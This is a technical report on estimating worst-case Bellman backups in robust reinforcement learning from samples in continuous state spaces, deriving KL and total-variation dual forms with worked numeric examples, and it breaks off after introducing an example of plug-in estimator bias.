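# Estimating worst-case Bellman backups from samples in continuous state spaces

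## The worst-case backup and the data available to estimate it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from records of what earlier actions led to. Most of its methods assume that the system in which the agent will act behaves like the system that produced the records. Robust reinforcement learning instead looks for a way of acting that still works well when the two systems differ within stated limits. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mobile robot whose mass and friction differ from its simulator's settings, and notes that ordinary methods can fail dramatically under even mild changes of this kind.

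The usual remedy is to value each action under the worst distribution over next states within some distance of the one that generated the data. This value is hard to estimate because every sample comes from the generating distribution rather than the worst one, and because in a continuous state space, such as positions and velocities, the same state almost never occurs twice.

### Markov decision processes and the ordinary backup

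The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with distribution $P_{s,a}$. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

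The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the first action is $a$ and later actions follow $\pi$. For an optimal policy, $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$, so an agent that knows the optimal $Q$ can act optimally by choosing the action that maximizes $Q(s,a)$ in each state.

The ordinary Bellman backup computes the optimal $Q$ step by step. It takes a provisional $Q$ and returns a new one:

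$$(T^\circ Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{s,a}}\big[\max_b Q(s',b)\big].$$

Taking maxima and averages cannot enlarge the gap between two functions, and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks it. If two functions differ by at most $\delta$, they therefore differ by at most $\gamma\delta$ after a backup. This makes the backup a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, the optimal $Q$, and repeated backups converge to it from any starting function.

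A table can store $Q$ in a small finite problem, but not in a continuous one. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) replaces the table with a sequence of regressions, a method called fitted Q-iteration. The data are records $(s,a,r,s')$. The first regression predicts $r$ from $(s,a)$. Each later regression uses the same inputs but changes the target to $r+\gamma\max_b \hat Q(s',b)$, where $\hat Q$ is the function fitted in the previous round.

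Each target uses a single random next state, so it is noisy, but its expectation is exactly the backup. Least-squares regression estimates the conditional expectation of the target given the input, so the noise introduces no systematic error. Ernst and colleagues bound the loss from stopping early by $2\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)^2$ for exact backups and rewards of size at most 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loss after 100 rounds is at most about 0.005. Regression adds further error, and the fitted sequence may not converge. They prove convergence for regression methods that output a weighted average of the training targets, with weights that stay the same from round to round. In their experiments, a tree method that violates this condition consistently outperformed the variant that meets it.

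### The uncertainty set and the worst-case backup

Call the transition distribution that generated the data the nominal model, $P^\circ$. The uncertainty set at a state-action pair contains every next-state distribution within distance $\rho$ of the nominal one:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\{P : D(P,P^\circ_{s,a})\le\rho\}.$$

$D$ stands for some measure of distance between distributions, and $\rho$ is the radius. The worst-case backup replaces the expectation in the ordinary backup by the smallest expectation over this set:

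$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\max_b Q(s',b)\big].$$

The framework comes from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both treat the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imagined adversary, often called nature, picks the transition distributions that are worst for the agent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the operator the same way.

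The backup can handle one state-action pair at a time only because each pair has its own uncertainty set, so the adversary's choice at one pair does not limit its choices at the others. This property is called rectangularity, and Iyengar's technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) describes it as a form of independence. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general without rectangularity. It also treats a weaker adversary that has one budget per state and must commit before seeing the action. This version is less pessimistic, but the best policy may have to randomise.

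Suppose a robot's real floor has more friction than the simulator's. The change affects all state-action pairs together, but a rectangular adversary can independently pick high friction for some pairs and low friction for others. The set then contains systems that no physical floor could produce, and the resulting policy guards against them too. Rectangularity also lets the adversary make a new choice each time the same pair recurs, which Iyengar acknowledges is the wrong model when the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown. However, he proves that against a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step, an adversary that can change its choice does no more harm than one whose choice is fixed.

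The worst-case backup is a contraction too, with the same factor $\gamma$. Take two functions $U$ and $V$ on the states, and let $P$ be a distribution that comes within a tiny $\epsilon$ of the worst case for $V$. The worst case for $U$ can be no higher than $\mathbb{E}_P[U]$, since $P$ is one of the candidates. So

$$\inf_{P'}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[U]-\inf_{P'}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[U-V]+\epsilon\;\le\;\max_s|U(s)-V(s)|+\epsilon.$$

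Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives the other direction, and $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. Hence the worst-case backup has a unique fixed point, the robust value, and iteration converges to it. The maximum of this fixed point over actions at $s$ is the highest expected return that any policy can guarantee from $s$ against every model in the uncertainty set. Iyengar proved this for discrete states. He remarks that many of the results extend further, but does not address the measure-theoretic conditions that continuous states would require.

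### Three distances, three adversaries

The choice of $D$ settles what the adversary may do. Three choices dominate the literature.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^\circ)=\mathbb{E}_P[\log(P/P^\circ)]$. A KL adversary can change the probabilities of next states that the nominal model produces, but it cannot add next states that the nominal model never produces, because the logarithm would become infinite. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also study the reversed divergence, which does allow new next states. In this report, "KL ball" refers to the version with $P$ as the first argument.

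Total variation (TV) distance is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, $\tfrac12\|P-P^\circ\|_1$. A TV adversary may move up to $\rho$ of probability from some next states to any others, including those with zero probability under the nominal model. In an example from Ho and colleagues, four next states have values 4, 3, 2 and 1. As the radius grows, the adversary takes probability first from the state with value 4, then from those with values 3 and 2 in turn, and moves all of it to the state with value 1.

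The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other, so it requires a distance between states. A Wasserstein adversary may move next states any distance, as long as the average displacement is at most $\rho$. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) applies Wasserstein ambiguity sets to problems with a finite number of steps.

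A small case, Example A, makes the differences concrete. From some state-action pair the nominal model leads to one of three next states:

| Next-state value | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

Ignoring the reward and discount, the expected next-state value under the nominal model is $6+1.5+0.2=7.7$. The fourth state, which has value 0 and could represent a robot that has fallen over, has probability 0 under the nominal model. A TV adversary with $\rho=0.1$ moves probability 0.1 from the state with value 10 to the fallen state, which lowers the expectation to 6.7. If the fallen state did not exist, the adversary would move that probability to the state with value 2, and the expectation would be 6.9. A KL adversary cannot put any probability on the fallen state, so the expectation cannot drop below 2 at any radius. The worst case for a Wasserstein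 adversary cannot be computed from the table, because it lists the states' values but not their locations.

The support of a distribution is the set of next states it can produce. In Example A, the nominal support is the three states with values 10, 5 and 2. Allowing the adversary to put probability on states outside this support changes the worst-case value by 0.2, even at this small radius.

### Why one next state suffices for one backup and not for the other

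Suppose the data contain only one next state for the state-action pair in Example A. Its value is 10, 5 or 2, and averages 7.7 over many repetitions of the experiment. This single draw is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the ordinary backup, which is all that fitted Q-iteration requires.

The same draw is a biased estimate of the worst case, because it averages 7.7 and the target is 6.7. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in general, a nominal sample gives a biased estimate of the robust target. No fixed formula $h$ can turn the observed value into an unbiased estimate for every nominal model. If the nominal model always leads to the state worth 10, then with $\rho=0.1$ the adversary moves a tenth of the probability to the fallen state and the worst case is 9, so $h(10)$ must be 9. By the same reasoning, $h(5)$ must be 4.5 and $h(2)$ must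 be 1.8. In Example A these corrected values average 6.93, but the worst case is 6.7.

This is because the average of any fixed formula applied to one sampled next state is linear in the nominal probabilities, and the worst case is not. The adversary takes its tenth of the probability from the best next state and none from the others. If the only sample is a next state worth 5, we cannot tell whether it is the best possible next state, which should lose probability, or a middling one, which should lose none.

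A simpler nonlinear quantity, the square of the mean, shows how more data would help. In Example A it is 59.29. The square of a single draw averages 67.9, while the product of two independent draws averages 59.29. The need for two or more independent next states from the same pair to estimate a nonlinear function of an expectation without bias is called double sampling.

If one could draw the next state from the worst-case distribution itself (probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in Example A), that state's value would be an unbiased estimate of the worst case. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* approximates such draws for TV sets by resampling nominal next states according to thresholds. These thresholds depend on the value function, and the algorithm must estimate them from data before using them. It therefore works in stages, holding the value function fixed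 while it estimates the resampling parameters.

### Simulator, trajectory, dataset

How much of this difficulty can be overcome depends on how the data arise.

With simulator access, also called a generative model, the learner can draw as many independent next states as it likes from any state-action pair. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) take $N$ draws from every pair, count how often each next state occurs, and compute the worst-case backup over an uncertainty set centered on those frequencies. Much of the theory also assumes simulator access. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* covers robust problems only in this case, to avoid the complications of other ways of collecting data.

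A learner with a single trajectory sees one run of the system and cannot reset it to an earlier state. Each next state is the starting point of the following step, so the records depend on one another, and the learner gets a second draw from a state-action pair only when the system happens to return there. In a small finite problem it does return, and estimates can improve with each visit. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) showed that ordinary fitted Q-iteration can learn from a trajectory generated by another policy, even when both states and actions are continuous, provided the trajectory is rich enough. The method replaces the maximisation over actions with a search through a restricted set of policies, and its guarantee applies only to the ordinary backup.

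An offline dataset is a fixed collection of records $(s,a,r,s')$, each with one next state. Panaganti and colleagues assume that the state-action pairs come from some distribution $\mu$ and the next states from the nominal model. They also assume that $\mu$ covers, up to a bounded ratio, every pair that any policy would visit under the nominal model. The learner doesn't know the nominal model, so it doesn't know the uncertainty set around it either. *DR-SAC* (2025) adapts a standard algorithm for continuous actions to KL balls. It lists the unknown nominal distribution among its main obstacles, along with the computation needed to solve a separate minimisation for every pair.

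### What continuity changes

When next states have a probability density, the chance of landing twice on exactly the same state is zero. Even a trajectory of a billion steps therefore contains only one next state for each state-action pair it visits, as does an offline dataset. Counting frequencies, as Shi and colleagues do, then assigns probability 1 to the single next state observed and gives no estimate for unvisited pairs. The number of samples they require also grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions, so their result doesn't apply when both are infinite. A simulator that can be reset to an exact state can provide repeated samples from the same pair, but only for the finitely many pairs one has time to query.

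The original way of choosing the radius also fails in a continuous space. Iyengar chose $\rho$ so that the KL ball would contain the true distribution with a given confidence. The radius is then a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are states, divided by twice the number of draws from the pair. With the three reachable next states of Example A and 100 draws, 95 per cent confidence gives a radius of about 0.03. In a continuous space there is one draw from the pair and the number of states is infinite, so the formula gives no radius. The radius must then be chosen by judging how far the real system may stray from the nominal one, rather than computed from the data.

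Ordinary fitted Q-iteration still works despite these limitations because regression pools records from neighbouring pairs. If the nominal model varies smoothly, a hundred nearby pairs with one next state each are roughly as informative as a hundred draws from one pair for estimating an expectation under the nominal model. The worst-case backup is an expectation under a different distribution, from which we have no samples. To estimate it by regression, we must first rewrite the minimum over distributions as a maximum over one or two scalar variables, with every expectation taken under the nominal model.

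## Dual forms for KL and total-variation balls

KL divergence and total variation distance both depend on the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, so the same derivation turns both minimisations into maximisations over $\lambda$ and $\eta$. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the states are, and its dual is derived differently.

Let $V(s')=\max_b Q(s',b)$ be the value of a next state, and let $\mathbb{E}^\circ$ be the expectation over $s'$ drawn from the nominal model at $(s,a)$. The dual forms rewrite the smallest expectation of $V$ over the uncertainty set.

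### The adversary as a reweighting

Describe the adversary's distribution $P$ by its density ratio $L(s')=P(s')/P^\circ(s')$. A ratio of 2 at some next state means that the adversary makes that state twice as likely as it is under the nominal model. In a continuous space, $L$ is a ratio of probability densities. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The $f$-divergence between the two distributions is

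$$D_f(P\,\|\,P^\circ)=\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[f(L(s'))\big].$$

The divergence is zero when the adversary changes nothing, since $L$ is then 1 everywhere. Setting $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives total variation.

An expectation under $P$ is a weighted expectation under the nominal model, $\mathbb{E}_P[V]=\mathbb{E}^\circ[LV]$. The adversary's problem is therefore to choose a function $L\ge 0$ that solves

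$$\min_{L}\ \mathbb{E}^\circ[LV]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}^\circ[f(L)]\le\rho,\qquad \mathbb{E}^\circ[L]=1.$$

The first constraint keeps $P$ inside the ball, and the second makes its total probability one. Every expectation is now taken under the nominal distribution, but the unknown is still a function, with one value for each possible next state.

### From a function to two numbers

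Attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the distance constraint and a multiplier $\eta$ to the normalisation constraint:

$$\mathcal{L}(L,\lambda,\eta)=\mathbb{E}^\circ[LV]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}^\circ[f(L)]-\rho\big)-\eta\big(\mathbb{E}^\circ[L]-1\big).$$

If $L$ satisfies both constraints, the second term is at most zero and the third is exactly zero, so $\mathcal{L}$ is no larger than $\mathbb{E}^\circ[LV]$. Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ over all non-negative $L$, with the constraints dropped, therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case for any $\lambda \ge 0$ and any $\eta$. The adversary can now choose a model at any divergence from the nominal one, but each unit of divergence beyond $\rho$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective it is minimising.

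Without the constraints, the choice of $L$ at one next state no longer affects the choice at any other, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each $s'$. Each of these asks for the number $t\ge0$ that minimises

$$tV(s')+\lambda f(t)-\eta t=-\lambda\Big\{t\,\frac{\eta-V(s')}{\lambda}-f(t)\Big\}.$$

The largest value that the expression in braces can take is, by definition, the convex conjugate of $f$, which is $f^*(x)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{xt-f(t)\}$, evaluated at $x=(\eta-V(s'))/\lambda$. Collecting the terms and taking the best of all the lower bounds gives the dual form:

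$$\inf_{P}\mathbb{E}_P[V]=\sup_{\lambda\ge0,\,\eta}\Big\{\eta-\lambda\rho-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}^\circ\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\eta-V(s')}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The argument so far shows only that the right side is no larger than the left. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) prove that the two sides are equal for every positive radius if $f$ is continuous at 1 and a mild condition on the nominal expectation holds. Bounded values satisfy that condition. The survey maximises losses and reinforcement learning minimises values, so the survey's loss corresponds to $-V$. The result covers continuous as well as discrete nominal distributions, whereas much of the robust reinforcement learning literature covers only finite state spaces.

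Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, carry out the same steps for the weaker adversary with one budget per state. All actions at a state then have the same $\lambda$ because they share a budget, but each action has its own $\eta$ because its probabilities must sum to one. They also allow the reward to depend on the next state, as when a shop's revenue depends on the stock left at the end of the day. The dual then uses $r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')$ in place of $V(s')$, since an adversary that changes the next state also changes the reward.

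KL and total variation differ in how they treat next states that the nominal model never produces. The ratio $L$ is undefined at these states, so the divergence needs a separate rule there. Each unit of probability moved to such a state adds the limit of $f(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. For KL this is the limit of $\log t$, which is infinite, so the adversary never moves probability there. For total variation the limit is one half, so adding a unit of probability at an unreachable state $s''$ changes $\mathcal{L}$ by $V(s'')+\lambda/2-\eta$. If this were negative for some state, the adversary could add probability there without end and drive the bound to minus infinity. The total-variation dual therefore also requires $\eta\le V(s'')+\lambda/2$ for every state $s''$, reachable or not.

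### Why the two-variable form suits sampling

For fixed $\lambda$ and $\eta$, the expression in braces is the expectation of a known function of $s'$ under the nominal distribution, so a single next state sampled from that distribution gives an unbiased estimate of it. Regression can then pool these estimates across neighbouring state-action pairs, as it does for the ordinary backup.

This does not contradict the earlier finding that no fixed formula works for every nominal model, because the best $\lambda$ and $\eta$ depend on the nominal model. The nonlinearity is now in the choice of these two numbers instead of in the expectation.

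The worst-case value is the maximum over $\lambda$ and $\eta$, so any pair other than the maximizer gives an expectation that is too low. An agent with badly chosen dual variables is therefore more cautious than it needs to be, provided the variables were not chosen using the sampled next states that also go into the estimate.

### KL: exponential weights

For $f(t)=t\log t$, the derivative of $xt-t\log t$ is zero at $t=e^{x-1}$, and the value there is also $e^{x-1}$. The two-variable dual for a KL ball is therefore

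$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0,\,\eta}\Big\{\eta-\lambda\rho-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}^\circ\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\eta-V(s')}{\lambda}-1\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

In Example A, the next-state values are 10, 5 and 2, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For a radius of about 0.194, the best dual variables are $\lambda=5$ and $\eta\approx11.76$. A single sampled next state then gives an estimate of 8.18 if its value is 10, 3.68 if its value is 5, and $-2.17$ if its value is 2. The last estimate is lower than any value in the example, but the nominal average of the three estimates is 5.79, which is exactly the worst case. The standard deviation of a single estimate is about 3.3, compared with 2.9 for the next-state value itself, so robustness adds little noise in this example. Keeping $\lambda=5$ but setting $\eta=10$ lowers the average to 5.52, which errs on the side of caution.

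For a given $\lambda$, the best $\eta$ has a formula. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}^\circ\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\eta-V}{\lambda}-1\Big)\Big]=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta=\lambda-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big].$$

Substituting this back leaves a maximisation over one number:

$$\inf_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[V]=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

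This is the more common form. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) use it in the Bellman backup in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, and credit the identity to Hu and Hong (2013). In their problem, the adversary can also change the distribution of a random reward. The reward and next state have separate KL balls, so the backup contains two such maximisations, each with its own $\lambda$.

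Values of $\eta$ are not comparable between papers. Kuhn and colleagues use $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$. This gives the same divergence, because $L$ averages 1, but it lowers the best $\eta$ by exactly $\lambda$. In Example A, the best $\eta$ would be 6.76 instead of 11.76, and the worst-case value would be the same.

Eliminating $\eta$ makes the dual harder to estimate from samples, because the logarithm is then outside the expectation. If a single sampled next state replaces the expectation, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so $-\lambda\log e^{-V/\lambda}$ equals $V$ for every $\lambda$. In Example A with $\lambda=5$, this one-sample estimate of the first term averages 7.7, while the term's true value is 6.76. The one-variable form is easier to optimise when the nominal distribution is known, but it brings back the double-sampling problem that the two-variable form avoids.

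*Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) traces the logarithm to the normalisation constraint. If the adversary could choose non-negative weights with any total, the conjugate of the KL divergence would be $\mathbb{E}^\circ[e^{g}]-1$ for a function $g$ of the next state. Requiring the weights to be a probability distribution changes it to $\log\mathbb{E}^\circ[e^{g}]$. The two-variable dual leaves the total free and uses $\eta$ to correct it, so solving for $\eta$ imposes the constraint exactly and produces the logarithm.

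### What the KL adversary does

The derivation also identifies the worst-case distribution. At each next state the best ratio is $L=\exp((\eta-V)/\lambda-1)$, and with the best $\eta$ this becomes

$$P(s')=P^\circ(s')\,\frac{e^{-V(s')/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}^\circ[e^{-V/\lambda}]}.$$

The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by a weight proportional to $e^{-V/\lambda}$ and rescales. If one state is worth $\lambda$ less than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of $e\approx2.72$. A small $\lambda$ therefore reweights the nominal model strongly, and a very large $\lambda$ leaves it almost unchanged.

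The radius $\rho$ determines the optimal $\lambda$. The derivative of the one-variable objective with respect to $\lambda$ is the KL divergence of this reweighted distribution from the nominal one, minus $\rho$. At a maximum with $\lambda>0$ the derivative is zero, so the divergence equals $\rho$ and the worst-case distribution lies on the boundary of the KL ball.

For Example A with $\lambda=5$, the three products of probability and weight are

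$$0.6\,e^{-2}\approx0.0812,\qquad 0.3\,e^{-1}\approx0.1104,\qquad 0.1\,e^{-0.4}\approx0.0670.$$

They sum to 0.2586. Dividing each by the sum gives worst-case probabilities of about 0.314 for the state worth 10, 0.427 for the state worth 5 and 0.259 for the state worth 2. The expectation is 5.79, and the divergence from the nominal distribution is 0.194. The dual gives the same value, since $-5\log0.2586\approx6.76$ and $6.76-5\times0.194\approx5.79$. At the same radius, the dual gives 5.55 for $\lambda=3$ and 5.31 for $\lambda=10$, so the maximum lies between them.

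The case $\lambda=0$ needs a limit, because the formula divides by $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the lowest value with positive nominal probability dominates the expectation. Suppose this value is $m$ and has probability $p$. For small $\lambda$ the objective is then close to

$$m+\lambda\big(\log(1/p)-\rho\big).$$

At $\lambda=0$ the dual objective equals $m$, the essential minimum of $V$, which is the lowest value that the nominal model can produce. Let $p$ be the nominal probability of that value. If $\rho$ is at least $\log(1/p)$, raising $\lambda$ above zero does not increase the objective, and the worst case is $m$ itself. In Example A this happens once $\rho$ reaches $\log10\approx2.30$, where the adversary can put all probability on the state worth 2. When the value of the next state has a continuous distribution, $p=0$, so $\log(1/p)$ is infinite and the best $\lambda$ is positive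 at every finite radius.

Kuhn and colleagues work out a continuous case in closed form. Suppose the next state is normally distributed and $V$ is a linear function of it, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}^\circ[e^{-V/\lambda}]=m-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda},$$

the best price is $\lambda=\sigma/\sqrt{2\rho}$, and the worst-case expectation is $m-\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. The adversary shifts the mean of the next state and leaves its covariance alone. The loss grows with the square root of the radius, so even a small KL ball has a noticeable effect. Although Example A is far from normal, putting its mean and standard deviation into this formula gives 5.87, close to the exact 5.79.

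### Total variation: a threshold

For $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, the conjugate depends on where $x$ falls:

$$f^*(x)=\begin{cases}-\tfrac12 & x\le-\tfrac12,\\ x & -\tfrac12\le x\le\tfrac12,\\ +\infty & x>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Below $-\tfrac12$, the best ratio is $t=0$, so the adversary removes the next state. Between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, the best ratio is $t=1$, so the adversary leaves the state's probability unchanged. The two cases meet at $V(s')=\eta+\lambda/2$.

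It is convenient to use this dividing line as the variable. Rename $\eta+\lambda/2$ as $\eta$, so that $\eta$ is now a threshold on next-state values. The dual objective becomes

$$\eta-\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[(\eta-V(s'))_+\big]-\lambda\rho,$$

where $(x)_+$ means $\max(x,0)$. The extra condition about unreachable states becomes $\lambda\ge\eta-\inf_{s''}V(s'')$. Since $\lambda$ now only lowers the objective, the best choice is the smallest one allowed. This gives the form that Panaganti and colleagues use for their robust version of fitted Q-iteration:

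$$\inf_{\mathrm{TV}(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[V]=\sup_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[(\eta-V(s'))_+\big]-\rho\big(\eta-\inf_{s''}V(s'')\big)_+\Big\}.$$

The infimum runs over all states, including those that the nominal model never reaches from $(s,a)$, so it is not a nominal expectation and cannot be determined from sampled next states alone. Panaganti and colleagues set it to zero by assuming a fail-state with no reward and no way out, like the fallen state in Example A.

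The first two terms simplify because $\eta-(\eta-V)_+=\min(V,\eta)$. The adversary caps every next-state value at $\eta$ and then subtracts a fixed penalty of $\rho(\eta-\inf V)$. Only one dual variable is left, and for a given $\eta$ the objective is still linear in the nominal distribution. It stays linear because the eliminated variable, $\lambda=\eta-\inf V$, does not depend on that distribution. In the KL dual, the best $\eta$ involves a nominal expectation, so eliminating $\eta$ makes the objective nonlinear in the nominal distribution.

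For chi-square divergence, $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, and *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024) lists the conjugate as $(x/2+1)_+^2-1$. Chi-square behaves like KL in this respect, because eliminating $\lambda$ leaves a square root outside the expectation.

### The quantile and the average below it

For $\eta$ above the lowest value, the objective changes with $\eta$ at the rate $1-P^\circ(V<\eta)-\rho$. It rises while more than $\rho$ of the nominal probability lies at or above $\eta$, and falls once less than $\rho$ does. The best threshold is therefore a $(1-\rho)$-quantile of the next-state value. This recovers the total-variation adversary described earlier, which moves probability $\rho$ from the highest values to the lowest.

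For values between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, Panaganti and colleagues search for $\eta$ between 0 and $2/(\rho(1-\gamma))$. An upper limit of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is enough, because the optimal $\eta$ is a quantile of the values and never needs to exceed the largest one. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.2$, this lowers the limit from 100 to 10.

Kuhn and colleagues write the same result in terms of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes up to a given share of the probability. In terms of values, their formula is

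$$\inf_{\mathrm{TV}(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[V]=\rho\,\inf_{s''}V(s'')+(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(V),$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(V)$ is the nominal average of the lowest $1-\rho$ of next-state values. The first term is the contribution of the probability that the adversary moves, and the second comes from what it leaves in place. Their informal description has the adversary moving probability away from high losses, but the distribution they construct takes it from the lowest losses, which are the highest values.

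The result is proved for a compact state space and an upper semicontinuous loss, conditions under which a worst state exists. If $V$ has no lower bound, its worst-case expectation over a total-variation ball of any positive radius is minus infinity. This happens in the normal example above, even though the KL worst case there is finite, at $m-\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$.

In Example A, let $\rho=0.2$ and include the fallen state, worth 0. The objective equals 1.6 at $\eta=2$, 3.7 at $\eta=5$, 5.7 at $\eta=10$ and 5.3 at $\eta=12$. The maximum is at $\eta=10$:

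$$10-(0.3\times5+0.1\times8)-0.2\times10=10-2.3-2=5.7.$$

The 0.8-quantile is 10, since values below 10 have total probability 0.4. Moving 0.2 of the probability from the state worth 10 to the fallen state also gives $7.7-0.2\times10=5.7$. The lowest 0.8 of the probability has an average value of 7.125, which gives the same result, $0.2\times0+0.8\times7.125=5.7$. With the threshold fixed at 10, the estimate from a single sampled next state is that state's value minus 2. The three possible estimates are therefore 8, 3 and 0, and their expected value is 5.7.

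A larger radius can lower the best threshold $\eta$. With $\rho=0.7$, the adversary removes all 0.6 of the probability from the state with value 10 and another 0.1 from the state with value 5. The best $\eta$ drops to 5, and the worst-case value is 1.2.

### The same example under both distances

The worst-case distributions for the two balls look quite different, although their expectations are close:

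| Next-state value | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Total variation, $\rho=0.2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| KL, $\rho\approx0.194$ | 0.314 | 0.427 | 0.259 | 0 | 5.79 |

The KL adversary moves 0.286 of the probability away from the best next state, which is more than the total-variation adversary moves. The resulting expectation is still slightly higher, because the KL adversary can move that probability only to the states worth 5 and 2, while the total-variation adversary moves all of the probability it takes to the fallen state.

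The similar radii in the table are a coincidence of the example, and a radius for one distance is a poor guide to the radius for the other. At $\rho=0.01$, the total-variation adversary lowers the expectation in Example A by 0.1, while the KL adversary lowers it by about 0.4 under the normal approximation. At large radii the order reverses, because the total-variation worst case reaches 0 at $\rho=1$ while the KL worst case never falls below 2.

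## Why the plug-in estimate of a single backup is too optimistic

The best dual variables depend on the nominal model, so a learner that has only samples must choose them from samples too. The direct way is to draw $n$ next states from one state-action pair and form their empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which gives each draw probability $1/n$. The learner then treats $\hat P_n$ as the nominal model and computes the worst case exactly:

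$$\hat G_n=\inf_{P:\,D(P,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[V(s')].$$

This is the plug-in estimator, without the reward and the discount factor. The centre of the ball changes, but its radius stays at $\rho$. Li and colleagues build their empirical uncertainty sets this way from simulator draws. For now, $V$ is a fixed function, so the only error comes from sampling next states.

### The direction of the bias

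Write $G(P)$ for the worst-case expectation over the ball centred on $P$. The target is $G(P^\circ)$ and the estimate is $G(\hat P_n)$. In the dual form, $G(P)$ is the largest of many expectations under $P$, one for each choice of $\lambda$ and $\eta$. Each of these is linear in $P$, and a supremum of linear functions is convex. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The empirical distribution averages to the nominal one, so

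$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(\hat P_n)\big]\;\ge\;G\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat P_n]\big)=G(P^\circ).$$

The plug-in estimate is therefore too high on average, or at best correct.

At the dual variables that are optimal for the true nominal model, the sampled dual objective averages exactly $G(P^\circ)$. The plug-in estimate is the maximum of the sampled objective over all dual variables, so on every dataset it is at least as high as the value at those fixed variables, and its average is therefore at least $G(P^\circ)$. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives this proof for losses, where the inequality is reversed and the plug-in estimate understates the worst-case loss.

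Convexity does not depend on the dual form, so the result also covers Wasserstein balls. For all three distances, the equal mixture of the worst-case distributions for two centres $A$ and $B$ lies within $\rho$ of the equal mixture of $A$ and $B$. The worst-case value at the mixed centre is therefore at most the average of the worst-case values at $A$ and $B$.

### Example B

Let the next state have value 0 or 1 with probability one half each, and let the KL radius be 0.1. The adversary lowers the probability of the value 1 to some $q$ with

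$$q\log(2q)+(1-q)\log\big(2(1-q)\big)=0.1,$$

which gives $q\approx0.280$. This is the true worst-case expectation, compared with a nominal expectation of 0.5.

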